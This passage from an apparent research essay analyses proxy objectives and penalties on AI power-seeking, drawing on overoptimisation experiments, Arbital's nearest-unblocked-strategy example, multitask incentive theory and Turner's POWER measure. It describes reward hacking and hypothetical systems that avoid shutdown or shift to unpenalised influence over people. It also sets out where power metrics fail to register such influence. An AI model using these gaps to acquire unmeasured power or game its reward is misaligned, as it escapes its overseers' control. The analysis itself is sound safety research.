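| Proxy is happiness, start (3, 3) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2.40 | 1.75 |
| Proxy is happiness, start (2, 2) | Yes | Yes | No | 2.40 | −0.25 |
| Sigmoid true utility, start (3, 3) | No | Yes | Yes | 0.013 | 0.012 |
| x + y ≤ 5, proxy is y, start (2, 2) | No | No | No | 0 | −4 |
| Recommendation service | Yes | Yes | No | 5.9 | 1.9 |

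The ideal loss also shows how much utility is worth giving up to avoid a proxy. In the happiness example, suppose that finding out and optimising true utility would lower utility by one unit. People would end up with 5.64 instead of the 4.25 they would get with the proxy, so they should do it. If it lowered utility by more than 2.40, they would do better with the proxy. The actual loss shows whether to use the proxy or leave things as they are.

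### Which condition suits power

Neth does not discuss power, but the choice of condition matters when the omitted attributes are kinds of power. One such attribute is people's ability to correct or switch off the systems they depend on. Compactness helps little here. This ability cannot fall below zero, but Theorem 2 does not establish whether zero is low enough to leave people worse off.

Minimal Balance is easy to accept for almost any metric of human power, because it requires only that people in the best possible world have some power of a kind the metric omits. But Minimal Balance doesn't show that anyone would end up worse off than they are today.

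Actual Balance is the most useful of the three conditions because people can directly debate whether every possible world without a given kind of power would be worse than the present one. This is plausibly true of the ability to correct AI systems, since people who lost it could no longer fix other things that went wrong. But many people would give up the ability to find their way without a navigation app in exchange for much better health, so the condition probably fails there. It is thus more plausible for broad kinds of power than for narrow ones.

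If the attribute is an AI system's lack of power, it is at its lower bound when the system has as much power as the world allows. Actual Balance then requires that every world where this happens is worse than the present one. Someone who agrees with Carlsmith that humanity's permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe will probably accept this, but someone who expects a very powerful AI system to rule well may not.

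Actual Balance also depends on the starting point. Suppose each AI system in a series takes away some of people's influence. A later system starts from a worse world, so the condition may fail for that system even if people have lost a great deal overall. Detecting a gradual loss would require comparing each system's results with the same early state.

### Objectives with too little information

The results so far concern proxies that omit attributes. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider any proxy that scores outcomes, whatever attributes it includes, and ask how much information about people's preferences it must contain to be safe.

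Marklund and colleagues model a designer who has a true reward for each outcome, between −1 and 1. The designer gives the agent a proxy reward. The agent then learns fully how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues compare the agent's performance with two baselines. The "contemporary value" is the best expected true reward of a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's preferences. The "primordial value" is the expected true reward when an agent that knows the environment optimises a reward function unrelated to those preferences.

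Marklund and colleagues illustrate the difference with a humanoid robot. If an untrained neural network controls its joints, it falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. If a superintelligent robot instead maximises a score that an untrained network gives to camera images, it may rearrange the world into something nobody would recognise. They assume that the primordial value is close to 0 and the contemporary value is much higher. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between the two.

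Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a proxy must contain about the true reward if the agent's performance is to reach the threshold:

information ≥ D ÷ p

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over environments, for the outcome where this average is highest. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two biased coins, which measures how much their probability distributions differ. The first coin lands heads with a probability equal to the safety threshold, and the second with a probability equal to the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. D typically grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. Dividing by p accounts for the long list of alternatives the designer has to supply because most safe outcomes will turn out to be unattainable.

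For example, suppose the threshold is 0.5, the second coin's probability is 0.001, and p is one in a billion. D is then about 4 bits, and the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is a lot of human feedback but not an impossible amount. Marklund and colleagues arrive at far larger figures for a coding agent that runs an energy grid. In their example, an outcome is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs. They suggest that it might take terabytes to specify a single outcome, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

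This step is open to question because the information needed to pick out a safe outcome depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on the length of its description. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, ten bits are enough. Terabytes are needed only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare. Some kinds of outcome may be that rare, as recognizable images are among random arrangements of pixels, but the theorem doesn't prove that safe outcomes are.

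The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so the agent can't use what it learns about one to predict another. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the result to groups of outcomes with the same reward, but the groups are still independent. In practice, developers train reward models because people's judgements of some answers help to predict their judgements of others. To the extent that such predictions hold up in new situations, a safe proxy needs less information than the theorem suggests.

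The paper agrees with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that a fixed objective can be useful under weak optimisation and harmful under strong optimisation. Under a mild condition, some proxy with very little information does better than the contemporary value if a penalty keeps the agent close to the best uninformed policies. Marklund and colleagues call this "Goldilocks' Law". It shows that a suitable proxy and level of optimisation exist, but it doesn't show that a designer would find them.

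In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the system does harm by taking resources away from omitted attributes. Marklund and colleagues' model has no shared resource, and harm comes from the agent's ability to reach strange outcomes that the proxy scores wrongly. Even a metric that included every kind of power could fail in the second way if it contained too little information about which uses of power people would accept. Marklund and colleagues' model also avoids Neth's objection about utility functions with a floor, since its true reward never falls below −1. They define catastrophe by comparison with a world in which the agent does little, much as Actual Balance compares the end state with the start.

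### How true scores change in experiments

In 2023 Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a language model optimises an imperfect proxy, in an experiment that many others have followed. They used one fixed reward model, called the gold model, in place of human judges, and trained smaller reward models on its preferences to serve as proxies. As a language model optimised a proxy, its gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence between the original and optimised models, a measure of how far its behaviour had moved from the original, and later fell.

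Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested how far more data helps. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers, then had each proxy pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises by only about 40 percent over that range. The exact formula is less certain, because a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy. Either way, the returns to more feedback diminish steeply. In their theoretical model, the amount of optimisation a proxy can support also grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

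In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report the clearest recent measurements of a rise and fall. They trained language models to answer medical and scientific questions, using as the proxy a score that a cheap model, GPT-4o mini, gave each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, served as the gold judge and graded answers to a separate set of questions. Sonnet cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini, so using it for every training answer would have been expensive.

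On the medical questions, a model with 8 billion parameters reached its highest gold score, 31.2 percent, at around step 240. By step 600, its proxy score had risen to about 72 percent, while its gold score had fallen to about 28 percent. On the scientific questions, the gold score fell from 67.5 to about 46 percent. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Removing a random half of the criteria at each step reduced the fall on the scientific questions from 21.5 to 16.4 points.

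The gold judge is a language model and can make mistakes. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rises, although errors that vary with the answers might. They ran each condition only once. The criteria did ask for substance, but the cheap judge gave credit for it when it was missing, so the failure isn't purely one of omission. The experiment therefore supports the general claim about overoptimisation more than it supports Theorem 1.

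The problem can occur without a separate reward model or judge. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines with direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model directly on people's choices.

But optimising an imperfect proxy doesn't always make true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy that is always too high by the same amount. It ranks all answers correctly, so optimising it does no harm. The paper also cites Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who found that true reward can improve steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

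A fall from the start is compatible with Actual Balance, and *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports something close to it in a model trained for legal reasoning. At training steps 15, 30 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.342 and then to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 44 and then to 33 percent. That test is small, but in a larger one that compared the model before and after the full training run, 141 of 320 questions went from a correct to a wrong answer and only 4 from wrong to correct. The answers also became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. The medical and scientific scores above fell from a peak during training, but this model ended well below where it started, which is the kind of loss that Actual Balance predicts.

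## What happens when only some kinds of power are penalised

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model can represent a penalty on an AI system's power if each attribute is the absence of one kind of power.

### From attributes to kinds of power

Suppose an AI system can hold from 0 to 100 units of money and of influence over people. Each kind of power has an attribute equal to 100 minus the amount the system holds, so the attribute for influence is at its lower bound of 0 when the system has all 100 units. The output of the system's task is a third attribute. If the designers reward output and penalise money, their proxy includes the attributes for output and money but omits the one for influence.

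Theorem 1 shows that if the system settles on the highest possible proxy score, it ends with all 100 units of influence. The theorem applies only if more influence always lets the system produce more output, or the same output with less money.

No published work appears to apply the theorem to a penalty on AI power, so this is an inference rather than an established result. The closest work concerns rewards for increasing human power. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in warning that fully maximising their metric could drive any aspect of power it misses to a very undesirable state. In their 2026 paper, they go further and write that their metrics "will almost certainly miss" some potentially important aspects. In both papers, they therefore have the system favour high-scoring actions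 without always choosing the highest-scoring one.

### A task that needs a fixed amount of power

Two examples with invented numbers show what can happen under a partial penalty. In both, p₁ is the system's money and p₂ is its influence.

In the first case, a task needs exactly ten units of power, so p₁ + p₂ = 10. The effort of gaining power is (p₁² + p₂²)/2, so each further unit of either kind is harder to get than the last. The designers add a penalty of λ per unit of money, p₁, and the system minimises effort plus penalty. Substituting 10 − p₁ for p₂ and setting the derivative to zero gives p₁ = 5 − λ/2 and p₂ = 5 + λ/2, for any λ up to 10.

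| Penalty (λ) | Money | Influence | Total power | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 29 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 50 |

The system's total power stays at 10 and the task takes twice as much effort, even though the metric shows power falling from 5 to 0. Whether people benefit depends on which kind of power is more dangerous. The full penalty cuts the harm from 20 to 10 if a unit of money does three times as much harm as a unit of influence, but raises it from 20 to 30 if influence is three times as harmful as money.

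A penalty on both kinds of power wouldn't reduce the total either, because the task can't be done with less. It would only keep the split even. Influence stops at 10, well short of any maximum, because gaining it takes effort and the system's objective includes effort. The objective therefore doesn't fully omit influence, so Theorem 1 does not apply.

### A task with no natural end

Now suppose the task is open-ended. Output can be as high as p₁ + p₂, each kind of power can range from 0 to 100, and gaining power takes no effort. The system's score is its output minus 2p₁. Each unit of money adds 1 to output but brings a penalty of 2, so the system holds no money. Each unit of influence adds 1 to output and brings no penalty, so the system takes all 100 units. This example meets the conditions of Theorem 1.

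Let true utility be output minus (p₁² + p₂²)/20. People benefit from the output and are harmed by each kind of power in proportion to its square.

| Case | Money | Influence | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle system | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best possible state | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Penalty on money | 0 | 100 | −400 |
| No penalty | 100 | 100 | −800 |

The penalty halves the loss, so it is better than no penalty if the developers would run the system anyway. But people would be much better off if the system were idle, so if the developers run it only because the penalty reassured them, the penalty has reduced true utility by 400 units. Neth's condition of Actual Balance also holds if the system starts out idle, because true utility is at most −395 in every state where the system has 100 units of influence.

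These losses depend on how much power the system can gain. If the limit for each kind of power were 10 units instead of 100, true utility would be 5 with the penalty and 10 without it. At a limit of 20, it would be 0 in both cases, and at any higher limit both systems would do harm. A trial with a weak system could therefore suggest that the penalty is safe and only makes the system less useful, but that would not hold for a more capable system. The limit on influence corresponds to the omitted attribute's lower bound in Theorem 2, which guarantees harm only if that bound is low enough.

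Penalising more kinds of power reduces the harm in this example, but people are still worse off than with an idle system unless the penalty covers every kind. With five kinds instead of two, each kind that the penalty omits ends at 100 and lowers true utility by 400. True utility is therefore −1,600 if the penalty covers one kind and −400 if it covers four.

### Adding kinds of power one at a time

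Extending the penalty each time designers notice a kind of power they have overlooked may not be enough. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, explains why. In its main example, an AI system with the goal of making people happy plans to give them heroin. The programmers penalise that, so the system plans to use cocaine instead. After they penalise the AI for forcing any psychoactive drug on people, it plans to build a separate machine to administer heroin. When they block that too, it plans to pay people to administer the heroin, and finally to run an advertising campaign that persuades people to take it voluntarily. The last two plans use money and then influence instead of direct action.

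According to Arbital, this pattern requires a system that chooses actions for their consequences, so that whatever made the blocked plan attractive also makes a similar plan attractive. It also requires a domain too complicated for the designers to list every similar plan. In tic-tac-toe, they can check all nine squares and confirm that no other square works almost like the centre, but nobody can check every way of gaining power.

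Another post, *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, describes the replacement plan as very similar to the banned one and "maybe just as dangerous." The "maybe" matters because moving from a more harmful kind of power to a less harmful one is an improvement. A commenter objects that people who patch today's systems know them well enough to write fairly general patches. That seems plausible for money, where one rule could cover every payment, but less plausible for influence, which can come from ordinary helpful conversation.

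In a comment on the Arbital article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepts much of the reasoning but doubts that it describes a real disagreement. He thinks people are unlikely to build a system that maximises one thing and uses an ad hoc penalty to rule out some bad solutions, because this approach "looks totally doomed". But a penalty on whichever kinds of power are easiest to count would be such a design, and Hendrycks and Mazeika did propose penalising power directly, though they left open how to measure it. Turner's attainable utility preservation doesn't need a list of kinds of power, because it penalises changes in the agent's ability to pursue a set of goals.

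### Substitutes and complements

Two kinds of power are substitutes for a task if the system can use one in place of the other. They are complements if each is more useful when the system also has the other. Money is a substitute for many things because, as Heitzig and Potham note, one can use it to pay other people to make choices in one's favour.

Money and computing resources can be substitutes or complements, depending on the task and on what the system can buy. They are substitutes when a system needs a market analysis and can either run it on its own processors or pay a firm to do it. But to keep thousands of copies of itself running, a system needs both processors and money for electricity. If it can't get either of these in some other way, a limit on one also limits the use of the other. A metric's designers therefore can't determine in advance how each pair of resources will be related.

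This also complicates Hendrycks and Mazeika's idea of predicting the types and amounts of power that a task requires. If money and influence are substitutes, a task may require ten units of money, ten of influence, or any mix that adds up to ten, so there is no single correct prediction for each type.

The argument from Theorem 1 fails when the kinds of power are perfect complements. In the open-ended task, suppose output is the smaller of p₁ and p₂, so that each unit of output takes one unit of money and one of influence. With a penalty of 2 per unit of money, the penalty for producing any output exceeds the output's value. The system therefore holds no money, and without money its influence is useless. The score is then the same for any amount of influence, but if gaining influence lowered the score even slightly, the system would gain none. This result also requires a large enough penalty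 on money. At 0.5 per unit, the system would take 100 units of both money and influence.

Many pairs lie in between. The next table adds a case in which output is 2√(p₁p₂). Here each kind of power makes the other more useful, but more of one can partly offset a shortage of the other. The penalty is again 2 per unit of money.

| Output | If influence is free | If influence costs 0.6 per unit |
|---|---|---|
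| p₁ + p₂ (substitutes) | Money 0, influence 100 | Money 0, influence 100 |
| 2√(p₁p₂) (partial complements) | Money 25, influence 100 | Money 0, influence 0 |
| Smaller of p₁ and p₂ (perfect complements) | Money 0, influence makes no difference | Money 0, influence 0 |

Penalising money does not restrain influence if the two are only partial complements and influence is free, because a little more influence always adds to output. But if influence has its own cost, the penalty on money can make the whole activity unprofitable. If the two are substitutes, the same cost changes nothing. At a cost of 0.6, the system would take 100 units each of money and influence in all three cases if money were not penalised.

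A limit on how much output is rewarded can also restrain the system. If output above 10 earns nothing in the open-ended task, then ten units of influence are enough, and true utility is 5 if the system stops there. As with perfect complements, a small penalty on influence would give it a reason to stop. This works only if the system is confident that ten units are enough. If more influence makes success even slightly more likely, the system may have a reason to keep acquiring it.

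The penalty also restrains both kinds of power if doing nothing scores best. Suppose the task that needs ten units of power is now optional and earns 40 points. Without a penalty, the task takes 25 points of effort, so the system does it. With λ = 10, it takes 50, so the system declines and gains no power. But then the developers get no work from it, so they have a reason to lower the penalty. Once λ is below about 3.7, the system does the task again. At λ = 3, it uses 3.5 units of money and 6.5 of influence, which is more influence than it would use without a penalty.

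### Paying workers for only some of their tasks

Economists have studied a similar problem in employment. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, ask how to pay someone whose job includes tasks that the employer can't measure. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Tests can measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so critics feared that teachers would neglect these to prepare students for the tests.

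Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best bonus depends on how the tasks interact. If the teacher doesn't mind risk and does some of both kinds of teaching, the best bonus for each unit of measured basic skills is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the school of slightly more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the equivalent for thinking skills. C₁₂ is the rate at which effort on one raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is the rate at which effort on thinking skills raises the cost of more such effort. As *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) also explains, tasks are substitutes if effort on one raises the cost of further effort on the other, and complements if it lowers that cost.

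For example, suppose that B₁ and B₂ are both 1. If C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂ is 0.5, the tasks are substitutes and the best bonus is 0.5. If the ratio is −0.5, they are complements and the best bonus is 1.5, because rewarding basic skills also encourages the teaching that the tests miss. If the ratio is 0.5 but thinking skills are worth 3 instead of 1, the formula gives a bonus of −0.5, which means paying teachers less for higher scores. Teachers could then lower the scores without any effort, so the best the school can do may be to pay no bonus.

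A fixed wage is also best when tasks compete for the same time and one that can't be measured is essential. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who can check whether a contractor finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without those qualities, the homeowner should pay a fixed fee, because any bonus for punctuality leads the contractor to put all their effort into speed.

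Penalising only the kinds of power that designers can measure can be better than penalising none. In the open-ended task, dropping the penalty on money lowers true utility from −400 to −800. The fixed fee works in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model because they assume that people enjoy work up to a point, so a contractor will do some work of both kinds and has no reason to push either to an extreme. An AI system without a power penalty still gets a reward for output, which gives it a reason to gain both kinds of power. The counterpart of the fixed fee would be a weaker reward for output.

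Because the AI system is rewarded for output, it also responds when money and influence make each other more productive, so a penalty on one can restrain the other. This differs from Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, where it doesn't matter whether the two kinds of teaching make each other more valuable to the school, because the teacher is paid for measured performance rather than for that value.

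Holmstrom and Milgrom's other advice is easier to apply to AI systems. Employers can restrict what workers do instead of using pay to influence it, and the restrictions should be tightest where the work is hardest to measure. A salesperson on commission can therefore have more freedom during working hours than a bureaucrat on a fixed salary. For an AI system, this might mean limiting its contact with people if nobody can measure its influence over them.

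Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fast-food chains as evidence for their theory. Owners of franchised restaurants keep at least 90 percent of their sales, while managers of similar restaurants owned by the chain typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. They attribute this difference to who owns the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure. A manager with a large sales bonus might neglect that value because, unlike an owner, they have no stake in it. This fits the theory, but it is evidence about people and firms, not AI systems.

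*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to AI. An agent divides a limited budget of effort among several aspects of quality, only some of which are evaluated. The agent cares partly about its score and partly about what its designers want. Wang and Huang prove that it never puts more effort into the unmeasured aspects than would be best, and generally puts in less.

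The result is milder than in Theorem 1 if the agent cares somewhat about the unmeasured aspect. Suppose an agent divides 100 units of effort between two equally valuable aspects, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. If the agent gives the unmeasured aspect half the weight of the measured one, it divides its effort 80 to 20 instead of 50 to 50, and total quality falls by only about 5 percent. If it cares only about its score, it spends no effort on the unmeasured aspect, and total quality falls by 29 percent. An AI system with some aversion to power of its own might likewise gain too much uncounted power without taking all it could.

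Wang and Huang call the distortion inevitable, but their model assumes that all aspects compete for the same effort and that effort on one never improves another. If effort on one aspect did improve another, that could prevent the distortion.

They also argue that evaluation will cover a shrinking share of what matters as AI systems get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that neither tool shows alone. Something similar may be true of power. Access to a person's email and access to a payment system could together allow fraud that neither would allow alone. If a fifth of all pairs interact, there are 19 things to check with 10 tools (the 10 tools and 9 pairs) and 1,090 with 100 tools. Evaluators who checked each tool only on its own would cover about half of these with 10 tools and 9 percent with 100. But the share of pairs that interact might fall as the number of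 tools grows. A few combinations may also account for most of the danger, in which case evaluators who checked those first could cover much more than 9 percent of the risk.

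## Turner's measure of power as the average ability to reach goals

Turner's measure, POWER, scores a state by how well an agent could do from there, on average, at many different goals. Money, processors and influence all count as far as they help, so no one has to list the kinds of power to penalise. But someone still has to choose the goals and how to describe the world, and either choice can leave out a kind of power.

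### From average value to POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the measure as follows, and Turner's thesis keeps the definition:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, γ is the discount factor, and R is a reward function drawn from a probability distribution over goals. Whoever uses the measure must choose this distribution, and E is the average over it. R(s) is the reward for being in s now. V*(s, γ) is the optimal value, which is the total discounted reward from s onward under the best policy for R. The rewards must lie between fixed limits.

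The definition adjusts the average of V* in two ways. First, it subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer affect it. Second, it divides by γ/(1 − γ), the sum of the weights on future rewards, which turns the total into a weighted average of the reward per future time step. The average of V* alone tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1, because the weights on present and future rewards add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 for 0.99.

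For the robot that chooses between a kitchen and a study, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the average value of the hall from 9 to 99 and of each room from 5 to 50, although the robot can't do anything new. POWER stays at 1 in the hall, 0.5 in each room and 0 in the off state.

### Counting options

Suppose an agent can move in one step to any of *n* outcomes and then stay there for good. It will choose the outcome with the highest reward and collect that reward at every later step. The discount factor then makes no difference, and POWER is the average of the highest of *n* rewards.

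If the rewards are independent and uniform on [0, 1], one outcome gives a POWER of 1/2. With two outcomes, the higher reward is below x only if both rewards are, which has probability x². The average of the higher reward is the integral of 1 − x² from 0 to 1, or 2/3. Three outcomes give 3/4, and *n* outcomes give n/(n + 1).

The next table compares this with a distribution in which each outcome's reward is independently 1 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise.

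| Outcomes within reach | POWER, uniform rewards | POWER, rare rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.632 |

With uniform rewards, going from one outcome to two adds 0.167 to POWER, but going from 100 to 1,000 adds less than 0.01. A penalty based on this distribution would strongly discourage an agent from gaining a second option but barely discourage a powerful agent from becoming far more powerful. If rewards were rare, the penalty would barely discourage the first change and strongly discourage the second.

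The choice of distribution can also change which of two states has more POWER. Tarsney contrasts agents that are easy to please, which mainly want to avoid a few terrible outcomes, with agents that are hard to please, which mainly want a few excellent ones. He proves that some options can't be ranked without knowing the agent's goals, using a choice between two options with four possible outcomes. The first option, which suits agents that are easy to please, lets them rule out one outcome and get each of the others with probability 1/3. The second, which suits agents that are hard to please, lets them raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the others.

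An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 expects 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 expects 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. The average over both kinds of agent is therefore higher for the first option if more than half of the agents value three outcomes at 1, higher for the second if fewer than half do, and equal if exactly half do.

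### When two outcomes always have equal rewards

Suppose an agent can reach outcomes A and B, and every reward function in the distribution gives them the same reward. The higher of the two rewards is then the reward for A, so POWER is 1/2, as it would be if the agent could reach only A. If the agent can also reach a third outcome whose reward is independent of the other two, POWER is 2/3, instead of the 3/4 it would be if all three rewards were independent.

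For example, A might be a future in which an AI system has repaired a power station and the engineers still run it. In B, the station works equally well, but the engineers do whatever the system advises. If every goal in the distribution depends only on the electricity supply, each goal gives A and B the same reward. A system that gains the ability to bring about B gains influence over people, but its POWER does not change, so a penalty on POWER would not discourage it from doing this.

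This matters even when the rewards are not exactly equal. If A and B have the same reward 90 percent of the time and independent rewards otherwise, POWER is about 0.517. The second option adds only a tenth of what it would add if the rewards were always independent.

Tarsney's proofs exclude such cases with two assumptions. The first is that every region of possible utilities has some probability, which rules out exact ties. The second is that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes leaves the distribution unchanged, so nobody can single out one pair for near-ties. A designer who adopted both assumptions could not hide influence over the engineers in this way. But the second assumption treats all differences between outcomes alike, so whether people still make their own decisions would count no more than the colour of the station's walls.

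### What the power-seeking theorems establish

The theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* apply to worlds with finitely many states and actions, in which the agent always knows its state and follows an optimal policy. One state offers at least as many options as another if, after swapping the labels of some pairs of states, everything worth doing from the second is also possible from the first.

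The first result is that states with more options tend to have more POWER. Here, "tend" refers to the versions of a distribution over reward functions that result from reassigning the rewards among the states. For any distribution, at least as many versions give more POWER to the state with more options as give more to the state with fewer. The proof pairs each version that favours the state with fewer options with one that favours the state with more, obtained by swapping the relevant labels.

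The theorem doesn't protect a designer who has chosen a poor distribution. Suppose one state leads to A or B, another leads only to C, and A and B always have equal rewards. Both states then have a POWER of 1/2. In the two other versions of this distribution, C always has the same reward as either A or B, and the first state has a POWER of 2/3. The theorem therefore holds, but a designer who uses the original distribution still sees no difference between the states. Turner and colleagues mention an extreme case in which a distribution that rewards only being shut down gives the shutdown state the highest possible POWER.

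The second result concerns choices between actions. If the region one action leads to contains a relabelled copy of the region another leads to, the first action is optimal for at least as many versions of any distribution. This holds for every discount factor, but only if these actions are the only way for the agent to reach either region.

A further theorem covers agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. They tend to end up in larger sets of final states or repeating cycles, as long as the larger set contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one and neither shares states with the remaining useful cycles. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can't leave, so avoiding it is best under most reward functions if the agent can stay in several other states. For example, if an agent can choose between shutdown and two other final states, there are six ways to assign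 them the rewards 3, 2 and 1, and shutdown is best in only two. Turner and colleagues apply the theorem to the video game Pac-Man without its usual scoring, in a situation where a ghost kills the player if it goes left but thousands of other long-run outcomes are available in other directions.

None of these results shows that an agent will gather resources at people's expense. In his thesis, Turner argues informally that an agent with a million dollars and two years can reach far more final states than one with a thousand dollars and two months. He concludes that optimal agents tend to seek nearly all available resources, but describes this conclusion as speculation.

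Gaining POWER is also not always the best move for most goals. POWER is an average, so a very large benefit for a few goals can outweigh small losses for many. Suppose there are three equally likely goals. One action leads to a state worth 9 for the first goal and nothing for the other two, and another leads to a state worth 1 for each. The average value is 3 for the first state and 1 for the second, but the second action is better for two of the three goals. A state's high POWER score therefore does not by itself predict that an agent will try to reach it.

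### Thorstad's objections

Several of Thorstad's objections to these theorems also apply to POWER as a measure. One is that POWER covers the ability to reach any goals, so an agent could seek it to benefit people or save the whales. A system with a high score could do a great deal, but none of it need be harmful. A penalty on POWER would therefore discourage a medical robot from gaining either the ability to treat more diseases or the ability to resist its doctors.

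Thorstad's most direct challenge to the way POWER counts options is his Dreamland thought experiment. He replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep. An agent can move between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. With independent uniform rewards, shutdown has a POWER of 1/2, a room with two places to stay has 2/3, and a Dreamland with nine such places has 9/10.

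Anyone who accepts this conclusion can make agents safe by offering them Dreamland. The natural reply is that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but says it abandons the counting argument that made shutdown look unattractive.

Dreamland has the opposite problem to the power station, because its distribution counts differences that don't matter instead of ignoring one that does. If all nine states always had the same reward, the POWER of Dreamland would fall back to 1/2. But someone has to decide which differences between outcomes matter, and the formula can't supply that value judgement. Without such a judgement, a designer could raise a system's POWER score by dividing one outcome into many.

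Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on its own values, not on reassigned ones. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Reassigning his values could reverse this preference, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become a robber. Similarly, an AI system trained on reasonable data might reliably come to prefer shutdown to harming people, no matter how many reassignments of its values would favour harming them.

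This weakens the theorems as predictions more than it weakens POWER as a measure. A person who would never rob anyone may still be able to, and a metric of ability should include that. But if designers choose the distribution to represent the goals a system is likely to have, they need to know which goals training produces, and they can't learn that by counting reassignments.

Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They note that their use of "most" counts every reassignment equally, although some may be more likely than others. They also note that designers usually try to specify good reward functions, but add that it may still be hard to specify one that does not reward harmful power-seeking.

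Turner's thesis goes further by replacing optimality with a condition called retargetability. Roughly, whenever some setting of an agent's parameters, such as its reward function, leads it to choose A over B, it must be possible to rearrange that setting so that the agent chooses B over A. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts with five possible actions. For a simple learning algorithm that tries actions and then picks the one that seems best, at least four times as many reward assignments favour the four actions other than "down" as favour "down". This result does not cover an agent that always chooses "down" whatever its reward.

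The theorem also requires the rearranged settings to be among those considered possible, so it would not apply if training could never produce the reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown. The disagreement with Thorstad is therefore partly about what training can produce, which neither side's formal argument settles.

Tarsney, who responds to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, defends a narrower claim. Near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless their prospects were already very good or they stood to lose a great deal by seeking it. If nobody can get close to such power, the usefulness of power may predict little about what AI systems do. Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of real systems will be anything like random.

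### Abilities that POWER does not register

Even with a well-chosen distribution of goals, the measure would miss differences in skill, because the formula assumes that the agent follows the best policy for each goal. A beginner and a grandmaster in the same chess position, playing the same opponent, have the same POWER. The measure therefore overstates the power of a weak system, and it does not rise when the system becomes better at planning. Turner and colleagues include a version without this assumption, but using it requires a model of how well the agent would pursue each goal.

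Turner's measure leaves out information as a source of power for a similar reason. It assumes the agent already knows its state and how the world works, so the agent can't gain anything by learning more. Tarsney's framework counts information as power because an agent that learns something before it acts can base its actions on what it learns.

POWER also hardly distinguishes between holding a resource and being able to take it. Turner proves that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the POWER of the two states differs by at most the range of possible rewards times 1 − γ. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. If an AI system can take control of a company's funds in one step and return them in the next, its POWER is almost the same before and after it takes them. This makes sense for a measure of ability,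 but a penalty on POWER therefore gives the system little reason to leave the funds alone.

The metric can also miss power when the designer's model of the world is incomplete. The robot in the study has a POWER of 0.5, but its POWER would be 1 if it could get a passer-by to let it into the kitchen in one step. A designer whose model leaves out the passer-by would still calculate 0.5. This error is likely in practice because influence over people often depends on details that are hard to model.

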